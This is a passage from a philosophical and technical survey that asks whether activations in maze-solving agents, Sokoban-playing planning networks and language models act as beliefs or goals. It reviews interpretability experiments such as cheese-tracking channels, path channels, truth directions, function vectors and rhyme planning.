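Their behavioural arguments mainly target a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which an agent is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it optimises for that outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from looking for it. Similarly, if a black hole will pull the mouse in whichever way it moves, any behaviour is optimal for reaching the black hole. These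 cases are only a small problem for the five-step test, because it requires that different settings of R lead to different outcomes. In a maze where nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, the test gives no result, and the researcher has to use another maze.

Granularity is a more serious problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or just to have it. A researcher can separate any two of these goals if they can build a situation in which the goals lead to different behaviour, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece. But some distinctions will always remain untested, so a result about R holds relative to the contents that the researcher compared.

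This affects R's content more than its direction of fit. If R might represent either "the cheese is at X" or "something yellow is at X", it can be belief-like on both readings. A researcher who states the proposition being tested can therefore leave many finer distinctions open and still find out whether the network changes R to match the world or acts to make the world match R.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to looking inside networks is that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers performed no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure, but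 think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment is evidence against a universal goal detector that works on the weights of any network. The direction-of-fit test doesn't need one, because it involves finding a candidate representation in a single network's activations and then intervening on it. The networks in the experiment were trained for different tasks, but sorting points is unlike pursuing a destination, and it isn't clear that any of them represented an outcome to bring about.

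The test faces a greater problem when several states in a single network represent the same thing. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location in one maze-solving network. Overwriting one such state may have little effect because the others still carry the original value. Researchers would have to edit all of them together, and might not know whether they had missed any.

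Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that a goal need not be inside the agent. For example, a mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If so, a network might reliably get the mouse to the cheese even though no probe could find a destination in it. The five-step test would then have no candidate to test, but that would not show that the network was harmless or aimless.

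But whether a whole agent is goal-directed is a different question from what happens to one of its states when that state and the world don't match. Researchers choose the candidate, the content and the range of mazes, and others could reasonably choose differently. Once those choices are made, whether the mouse stays at X doesn't depend on the researchers' judgment. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measurements of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measurements in appropriate settings. For this test, that means reporting the contents compared, the kind of updating, and how long an edit lasts when nothing contradicts it.

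## Agents trained on mazes and puzzles

The mouse and cheese in the earlier examples come from a real maze-solving agent, from the same project as the CoinRun agents. Mini and colleagues looked for the agent's goals in its activations. Researchers have since done similar work on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These networks are small enough to examine closely, and their worlds are simple enough that anyone can see whether a state matches the world.

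### A network that tracks cheese

The maze network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so its output is a stack of grids, called channels, that keep the layout of the image. At each step the network receives a 64 × 64 pixel picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse up, down, left or right or keeps it in place. The network has no memory of earlier steps. During training the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the run.

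When the cheese is outside the top right corner, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, they could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, one of the three, predicted the outcome even when they controlled for the number of steps. An agent looking for the shortest route would not need straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, and that seeing cheese nearby helps to activate one of them.

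The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found the 11 channels whose activations followed it. They then replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's move mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese location they encode.

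They could also redirect the mouse by hand. They set a single activation in one channel, number 55, to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the direct path from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁))^(1/n)

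In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. P is an average per move rather than a success rate. On a ten-step path, a P of 0.695 means that the mouse has only about a 3% chance of making all ten moves without a detour, although it may still reach the target by a longer route. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

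### A record of the cheese or a target for the mouse

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The channels represent the location of something the network often pursues, but that does not determine their direction of fit. The working definition gives a different result for each proposed content.

| Proposed content | When the picture shows it is false | What editing the channels brings about | Result |
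|---|---|---|---|
| "The cheese is at X" | Channels change | The cheese does not move | Belief-like |
| "The mouse is at X" | Channels endure while the cheese is at X | The mouse often heads for X | Goal-like |

Both rows are correct, so the channels can be read as either "the cheese is here" or "go here". Some other results favour the first reading. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze whose cheese was near the top right corner, the mouse went to that location. When the copied activations came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the location, as it often ignores real cheese that is far away. This makes sense if the channels encode where the cheese is and later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. It is odd for a target to have no effect just because it is far from the corner, though one could reply that a competing target had a stronger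 effect.

The "cheese vector" also seems more like a belief than a goal. Mini and colleagues computed it by running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then taking the difference in activations. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes the mouse behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector a second time had no effect. This is what we would expect if the vector represents the information that there is cheese in a certain place, since repeating that information should make little difference. If it represented the strength of a desire for cheese, adding more of it should have made the mouse more likely to go there. The evidence is only suggestive, since a desire might already have been at full strength.

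The researchers also made a vector for the top right corner of the maze. It is a better candidate for a goal than the first vector because the corner contains no object for the network to track. They edited a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding the resulting vector drew the mouse further into the corner. They suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. However, the two mazes differ only in whether there is an open path to the corner, so the vector might instead falsely represent that such a path exists. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, so something else in the network must be at least partly responsible for drawing it there.

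The most useful experiment would be to stop the network from seeking cheese and then edit the channels again, but that requires finding what makes it seek cheese. Watching what the mouse does after it arrives would not help much, because the network has no memory and a single edit does not last that long. Every training run also ended at the cheese, so the network never learned what to do on reaching a place where cheese should have been.

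It is also unclear which features of the cheese the network represents, as the granularity objection in the previous section would suggest. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes suited to this question. Its agents learn to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some mazes also contain a distractor that has no effect on the reward. A researcher who found channels tracking the red cross could replace it with a blue cross and a red ring, then check which one the channels tracked and whether the agent went to the same one.

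### Decoding and editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. The agents in this line of work use DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent convolutional network whose activations are laid out on a grid like the board. They are "model-free", meaning they were not given a simulator of the game to plan with. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that one such agent had a representation of its plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

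Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with three layers that run three times per step. They looked for two pieces of information about each square of the 8 × 8 board:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the level, and in which direction.

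Each square has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could assign these labels only after watching the agent finish the level. They then trained a linear probe to predict a square's label from the 32 activations at the same position in one layer.

Each probe's score is its F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely applies the label wrongly. In the second layer, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four directions, and the probe for the agent's own steps scored 0.82 or 0.83. A probe given only the raw contents of the square scored 0 on three of the directions and 0.31 or less on the fourth. Adding the surrounding squares raised its scores to at most 0.42, so the network had computed something that couldn't be read directly from the nearby squares.

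To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. In some levels the agent walked the route, and in others it pushed a box along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

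| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random vectors | Box goes the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to walking succeeded more often, but the edits to box pushes are better evidence that the network carries out what the edited state represents. Part of each edit marks the short route "never", which might work like a false report that something is blocking it. The agent would then be responding to a belief about the board rather than to a goal. When Bush and colleagues left out this part, success fell in both kinds of level, but much further for walking than for pushing, so the edits to box pushes depend less on it.

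*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) later applied the same probes to other recurrent Sokoban agents, with two and four layers. It also reports that, with a small computing budget per step, the best recurrent agent, which had four layers, outperformed the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. One explanation is that a recurrent agent can keep working on a plan from one step to the next. Recurrence isn't essential for planning, though, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent, a ResNet.

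### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a DRC agent's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the agent's three layers and classified 59 as "path channels". In a typical path channel, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away. With both kinds, the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

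Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent. Another eight represent the agent's next move, and the remaining 21 have no clear interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Erasing the path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random set of 37 path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

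One would expect this difference if the path channels hold plans and most of the others hold information that the network can get again from the picture. The picture shows where the boxes are, but it doesn't contain the network's plan.

The network builds a plan in four stages:

1. When the picture shows a box or a target, the weights activate path channels on the squares next to it.
2. Other weights extend these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two meet.
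3. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a route that has run into a wall and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. If two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third stage by making the negative activations positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Over 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They found the same main components in four more agents trained separately.

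The researchers also edited the activations to make the agent take a different next move. This worked in 86.3% of cases when they edited the channels for box pushes, and in 53.2% when they edited those for the agent's own path. The second figure is lower partly because the agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing the last group of channels before the output, which signal the next move across the whole board.

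Those last channels are the least goal-like of the three. Setting one of them to "left" makes the agent go left in any situation, like a trigger. A planned push can require different moves in different situations, because the agent first has to walk around to the correct side of the box. A high success rate in changing the next move therefore shows that a state is close to the output, and it isn't a good basis for ranking states by how much they resemble goals.

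### Box positions and planned pushes

The Sokoban agent's record of where things are is belief-like. When a box moves, the next picture shows it in its new place and the network's record changes to match. The records of targets also help the network plan, by sending signals that stop a planned route from running past its target. The interventions that Taufeeque and colleagues scored did not include the channels that hold these target records, so the evidence for their role in planning comes mostly from the network's weights. Still, a false record of a box's position could only make the agent plan badly, and would have no tendency to make it put the box there.

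Planned pushes are harder to classify. When researchers write "a box will be pushed right from this square" into the network, the agent usually goes on to push the box that way, so the representation passes the action side of the test. But it is also a forecast, and normally an accurate one. The probes can't show whether it is an intention or a prediction, because Bush and colleagues trained them on what the agent later did, and a probe trained this way would detect either one equally well.

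The observation side is difficult to apply because p is about the future. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, and its plans became more accurate during the delay. A plan should survive this delay, but so should a forecast that doesn't specify when the push will happen. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network dropped the route and found another. Intentions and forecasts should both lapse once what they are about becomes impossible.

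Another experiment separates forecasts from plans better. Bush and colleagues showed the network levels that contained boxes and targets but no agent, so no box could ever move. The network still formed plans connecting the boxes to the targets. These plans were all false as forecasts, but they contained the right pushes for solving the level, even though no agent was there to make them. This favours reading planned pushes as directives, although a forecasting mechanism might also fail in a kind of level that was absent from its training. In some of these levels the plan disappeared after many steps. Bush and colleagues could not explain why, but a forecast might well disappear after a long time in which nothing moved.

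A planned push is probably best described as a directive that also carries accurate information about the future, because the agent usually carries it out. The edited levels support this. The agent was going to take the short route when the researchers wrote in "the box will go the long way". That was an inaccurate forecast at the time, and it became accurate only because the network acted on it.

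### Value estimates

Many agents also learn a value estimate V for each state, which is the total discounted reward they can expect from that state onwards. In the standard method, called temporal-difference learning, the agent updates the estimate after every step:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward it has just received, V′ is its estimate for the state it has moved to, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves each time. Suppose that V = 5, r = 1, γ = 0.9, V′ = 2 and α = 0.5. The step suggests that the old state was worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is 2.2 less than the estimate. The update removes half of this error:

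V = 5 + 0.5 × (2.8 − 5) = 3.9

This looks like the revision of a belief, because the estimate changed when it disagreed with experience, and the procedure did nothing to make the state worth 5. But the correction comes only partly from the world, because V′ is itself an estimate. If V′ had been 6, the same step with the same reward would have raised V to 5.7. One step can therefore make an estimate worse, and the estimates become accurate only as information about actual rewards spreads through them over many steps.

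Value estimates are hard to classify because they describe how good a state is and can also guide choice. Suppose an agent always moves toward the reachable square with the highest estimated value, V, and a researcher sets V to 20 for a worthless square X. The agent will go to X from any starting point. The estimate now looks goal-like with respect to "the agent is at X", but it is belief-like with respect to its own content, "X is worth 20", because going to X does not make X more rewarding. If the agent is still learning, it will find little reward at X and V will fall, whereas a goal of being at X would have been satisfied when the agent arrived.

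In this respect the value estimate is like the cheese channels, which record a location and also steer the mouse. But a record of the cheese affects the mouse only if the network seeks cheese, while an agent that follows its value estimates has no further state that makes it seek value. One could place the desire in the rule "go where V is highest", which would leave V as a pure belief, or say, with Gregory, that judging something worth pursuing and wanting it are the same state. A similar question arises about signals of reward and wanting in animal brains. An experimenter can predict what the agent will do without choosing between these views, as long as they say which proposition they are testing.

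Some agents have value estimates that don't guide their choices. The Sokoban agents output a policy and a value estimate. The training algorithm uses the value estimate to measure whether results were better or worse than expected, but the trained agent acts on the policy alone. Overwriting the value output would not change the agent's next move, so this output fails the action side of the test. The update rule also stops running when training ends, so later results don't correct the estimates, even when they are worse than predicted.

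Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels act somewhat like value estimates, because the strength of their activations determines which of two routes the agent takes. But the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, so value estimates should be lower for longer routes, and the activations do not get weaker on those routes. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route links up first. To show this, they started the network with two half-finished plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter.

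Whether choosing the 13-square route is a mistake depends on direction of fit. If the activations are estimates of reward, they are wrong, since six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6. If they are preferences, they are not wrong, and the network favours whichever route links up first. Taufeeque and colleagues take the second view and describe the network as having a learned value that differs, harmlessly, from its training reward. The run-time test can't decide between these views, because the network's input includes the board but never the penalty, so no input could provide evidence that its estimate was wrong.

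### Subgoals

Most planned pushes are subgoals, which the agent pursues for what they lead to. This complicates the observation side of the test, because subgoals depend on beliefs about how to reach the final goal. Someone going to the bank for cash will drop the plan on learning that the bank is closed, even if they still want cash and can still walk there.

Bush and colleagues built levels that show this dependence in the Sokoban agent. One box and target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without extra time, the agent did this and solved none of 200 such levels. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, it solved the large majority. In similar levels, they watched the planned path grow backwards from the far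 end. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearer box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way. The agent needed more extra steps in longer corridors to solve at least half the levels, from none when the corridor was two squares long to three when it was 14.

They could also edit in the missing part of the plan. One edit added only "the agent will step into the corridor", and another added only "the box will be pushed aside". In the second layer, the agent edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. They suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts in the second layer or between the second and third. If so, the agent edit works only if it comes early enough for the network to adjust its plan for the box.

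For subgoals, the observation side of the working definition therefore needs a further condition, that input showing p to be false must leave p achievable and useful. An experimenter can then compare the effects of two inputs. Input showing that a box is not on square X should change a belief that it is there, but not a subgoal of getting it there. Input showing that having the box on X would no longer help should remove the subgoal, but not change the belief.

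Bush and colleagues tested something close to the second kind of change by removing a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route and left the old one available. The network switched to the new route in three of their five examples and kept the old plan in the other two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones. People also sometimes stick to an intention after a better option appears, so a subgoal that persists when a shorter route opens can still be goal-like.

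In agents that work with text, researchers can separate a subgoal from the beliefs it depends on by writing each down. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this for language models playing Sokoban. One model writes a subgoal for each of 300 board positions, a search of the game confirms whether the subgoal is feasible or blocked, and a second model has to act on it. The experiment keeps the board and subgoal the same but gives the second model either no extra text about the board, text irrelevant to the decision, or the relevant facts. If the relevant facts change what the second model does with blocked subgoals more than the irrelevant text does, its pursuit of those subgoals depends on its beliefs about the means of achieving them.

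Agents can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents trained in a game with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys, although only half were useful. A goal or a false belief could explain this, just as either could explain why Arghal and colleagues' language model picked up useless keys. But the agents may also just have had a habit of moving toward keys, in which case there would be no separate belief or goal state for a researcher to find and overwrite.

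### Policies with no separate goal state

The clearest examples of habit-like policies come from systems simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies, which choose each action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the agent's current observation. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a grid with lava in it. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent solved this version reliably but got stuck when either the goal or the lava was moved. The researchers had been able to predict this failure by reading the tree.

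A tree like this has no goal-like representation to test. It contains observations and actions. An experimenter could overwrite the observed position of the goal, but that position is a record of where something is, and the edit would do nothing if the tree never checks it. The agent did well in training because it had the right reaction to each situation it met there. A later version of the tree solved levels with the goal and lava in random places, so it must have taken their positions into account. It still had no state for the aim of reaching the goal apart from its checks and their results.

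A neural network's most general goals may be built into its weights rather than represented in its states. In the Sokoban agent, researchers have found states that represent particular pushes, but none that represents "every box is on a target". That aim seems to be built into the weights that start a plan at each box and each target. This would explain why the network still planned in levels with no agent, and why it could plan for five or six boxes when its training levels always had four.

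The maze network's tendency to go to the top right corner might also work this way. Nobody has found an activation whose removal stops it, and a network that was always rewarded for going to one region could learn to go there without representing it as a destination. Its pursuit of cheese might be similar, with the 11 channels supplying the location and the later weights turning that location into movement. Editing an activation could then change the represented location of the cheese without changing the network's aim of getting there, so researchers would have to study those weights or test the network in many mazes to learn what it will do in new ones.

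## Language models

A language model acts mainly by writing. Researchers looking for its beliefs usually study how it represents facts about the wider world, such as where Paris is, while those looking for its goals usually study how it represents text it is about to write, such as the last word of a line of poetry. Representations of upcoming text are especially hard to classify, because the model could be either predicting its next words or aiming to produce them.

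Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer computes a separate set of activations for each token in the text, one layer at a time. Components called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so later text cannot change the activations at an earlier token.

### Truth directions

Researchers usually look for beliefs by training a probe on a model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. Friedman and Duede give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". If a linear probe can label new sentences correctly, true and false statements separate along some direction in activation space, known as a truth direction.

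The early probes had a serious flaw. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained theirs on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that such probes failed on negated ones, like "Paris is not in France". Work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two directions, a general truth direction t_G and a second direction t_P that depends on whether the statement is negated. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If m is the average activation for the topic, the activation for a statement is roughly

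a ≈ m + τt_G + τqt_P

True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. A probe that has learned the first of these will separate negated statements in proportion to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, they cancel on negated statements, and the probe can't tell the true ones from the false ones. If t_P is stronger, the probe labels negated statements backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to find t_G alone, which also works for topics outside the training data.

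Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models. They could also make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, by intervening on that structure. Williams gives an example on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, saying that researchers can push a model's internal state towards the "false" region and make it respond as if Paris were not the capital of France.

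Is a state like this a belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, which Friedman and Duede summarise:

- Accuracy: the states are generally true, and their truth helps explain the system's success.
- Coherence: the states fit together, so that representing a statement as true goes with representing its negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state occurs across different subjects.
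- Use: the system relies on the states to produce its output.

The last condition already involves action. But as with the thermostat's reading, an effect on behaviour makes a state goal-like only if it tends to make the state's content true. Shifting the model's representation of "Paris is the capital of France" towards "false" changes the model's answers, but it doesn't tend to change which city is the capital. The state is therefore not goal-like with respect to that statement.

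There is less evidence on the observation side. Most of this work compares different statements, some true and some false, whereas the test requires evidence against a single statement. None of the four conditions requires revision, so a model could satisfy all of them with facts memorised in training that no new evidence would change. A researcher could test for revision by putting a convincing report that France has moved its capital to Lyon in the model's context window and checking whether the state for "Paris is the capital of France" moves along the truth direction.

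Friedman and Duede raise two further doubts. First, a probe might have found a property that usually coincides with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Researchers can reduce this worry by testing statements for which the two differ, like common misconceptions, but they can never rule out every such property. Friedman and Duede's larger worry is that the model might accept statements without believing them. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief.

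The second doubt matters less for direction of fit than for whether a model has beliefs in the full sense, because Velleman and Archer class both states as descriptive.

To assess whether language models have minds, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether the models have internal representations and whether they have the right dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, including informational, causal, structural and functional ones. But Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on use, the fourth of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

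### Five marks of an intention

Researchers have done much less to look for goals. Williams takes up the question in "Intention-like representations in language models?", where he lists five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. He explains them in the podcast interview:

- Directive function: an intention has the job of changing the world to match its content.
- Distance in time: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
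- Abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone else intends only to get a well-paid job.
- Commitment: an intention settles what to do and resists being reopened. Someone can want both to eat the cake and to lose weight, but shouldn't intend two incompatible things.
- Planning: an intention to go on holiday next summer leads to further intentions, such as buying tickets, and rules out others.

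Only the first property is about direction of fit. Desires have it too, and can still conflict with one another, so a state could be clearly goal-like without being an intention. A state may also have only some of these properties, or have them to different degrees, so Williams doesn't expect a yes or no answer. He applies the list to two classes of representation, function vectors and what Anthropic's researchers call output features.

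### Function vectors

If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" followed by the word "up", a language model will usually continue with "down", even without an instruction to give opposites. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for this ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. To find those heads, they used a method called causal mediation analysis. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the pairs no longer showed the relation, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Adding up the average outputs of the most effective heads gives the function vector for the task:

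v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

A researcher inserts the vector by adding it to the activations at the last token of a new prompt, in one of the middle layers. In Williams's example, the new prompt is the word "common", with no examples or instructions. The model writes "rare" when the vector for opposites is added.

This is good evidence on the action side. The vector leads to different words in different contexts, such as "down" after "up" and "rare" after "common". If each word counts as a separate behaviour, the vector produces one outcome through many behaviours, as Ward requires. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report a related experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the model's internal features for opposites and activated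 features for synonyms that they had found using an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. However, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, so the experiment may not show what those features do in ordinary use.

There is also evidence that function vectors are less general than they seem. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from different formats, such as open-ended questions and multiple choice, and found that the vectors were nearly orthogonal. The model seems to represent the task differently when the format changes, so calling one of these vectors "the goal of giving an opposite" would overstate its generality.

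Like the maze network's cheese channels, a function vector changes with the input. If the examples in the prompt change from opposites to synonyms, the vector changes to match. It can therefore be read as a description, "these examples pair words with their opposites", or as a directive, "give the opposite". If inserting the vector makes the model write an opposite, that doesn't show which reading is correct, because a model that normally continues patterns would also write one if it falsely represented the prompt as containing pairs of opposites.

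A better experiment would keep the examples but give the model a different task, such as naming the language they are in. If the vector describes the examples, it might well stay active without affecting the answer. If it is a directive, it should either disappear or interfere with the new task. Williams suggests that whether the vector describes or directs may depend on the stage of processing. The model produces no text while it reads the prompt, so a function vector active then may be descriptive, even if the same vector later directs what the model writes.

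### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that although the model writes one token at a time, it had selected candidates for the last word of the second line before it began writing that line.

To see inside the model, they built a more readable copy of part of it, called a cross-layer transcoder. This replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time and many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break after "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The researchers then tested this finding in the original model in several ways:

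- Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model favour "habit", and changed the words leading up to it.
- Injecting a feature for "green" made the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".
- The same edits had no effect at any token other than the line break.
- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

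The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" that leads into "a starving rabbit". In another poem, about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" led the model to write about stories that make the pages hop and bounce, which made the absurd ending fit.

This is one of the clearest results on the action side for any language model. If p is "the line ends with 'rabbit'", setting the state to p tends to bring p about after different first lines and through different words. Changing the injected word also changes the ending to match, though perhaps in meaning rather than spelling, since one of the sample lines for "rabbit" ends with "hare". The main limitation is that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others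 or their tool missed it.

The observation half of the test is harder to run. The activations at the line break can't change once computed, so finding "rabbit" there five words later doesn't show that a goal has persisted. A revision would have to appear in the activations at a later token. A researcher could force the model's second line to begin "His hunger was a powerful", which makes "rabbit" awkward, and check whether later activations still favour it. If the model returned to "rabbit", that would be evidence of a goal. If it switched to "habit", it might have dropped a subgoal that had become too hard to reach, or it might only have been predicting its own text.

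The "green" feature suggests that a single classification may not fit a feature in every context. It is also active when the model reads the word "green", even if the word is misspelled. There it is descriptive, like a place cell activated by the senses. At the line break, the same feature seems to serve as a target. A monitoring tool that labelled this direction in activation space "goal: write 'green'" would raise a false alarm whenever the model was only reading the word.

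### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Later studies disagree about how common this is, and part of their disagreement comes from the difference between a record and a target.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they took the difference between the average activations for first lines with each rhyme. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. The second line usually took the new rhyme, about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the edit. The words before the rhyme changed too. A line by Gemma 2 9B about a bird's wing ended with joy that "will sing" before the edit and "bathed in a golden light" after it.

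They also showed the model second lines that the models had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the missing word. It chose the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words already led towards it. They conclude that such planning is universal, even in models with only 1 billion weights.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reach a more restrictive conclusion because they distinguish between the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They ran 14 models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied activations from one run to the other at one of the two positions and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. These are the results for the largest model in each family when they copied all layers at once:

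| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. In that model, the rhyme information moves to the line break at around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for this to matter much.

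Editing the activations at "fright", the last word of the first line, may only make the model misread the line as ending in "fear". If the model looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme, it will then look for a rhyme for "fear", just as the mouse goes to the wrong square when researchers edit its record of the cheese. A false belief can cause this error even if the model has no target. The line break contains no word to misread, so a rhyme that the model stores and uses there is a better candidate for a target.

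Maar and colleagues' results are still some evidence of planning, because a model that looked back only when it reached the end of the line would not be expected to change the words in the middle. But those changes don't show when, or even whether, the model selected a particular rhyming word. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

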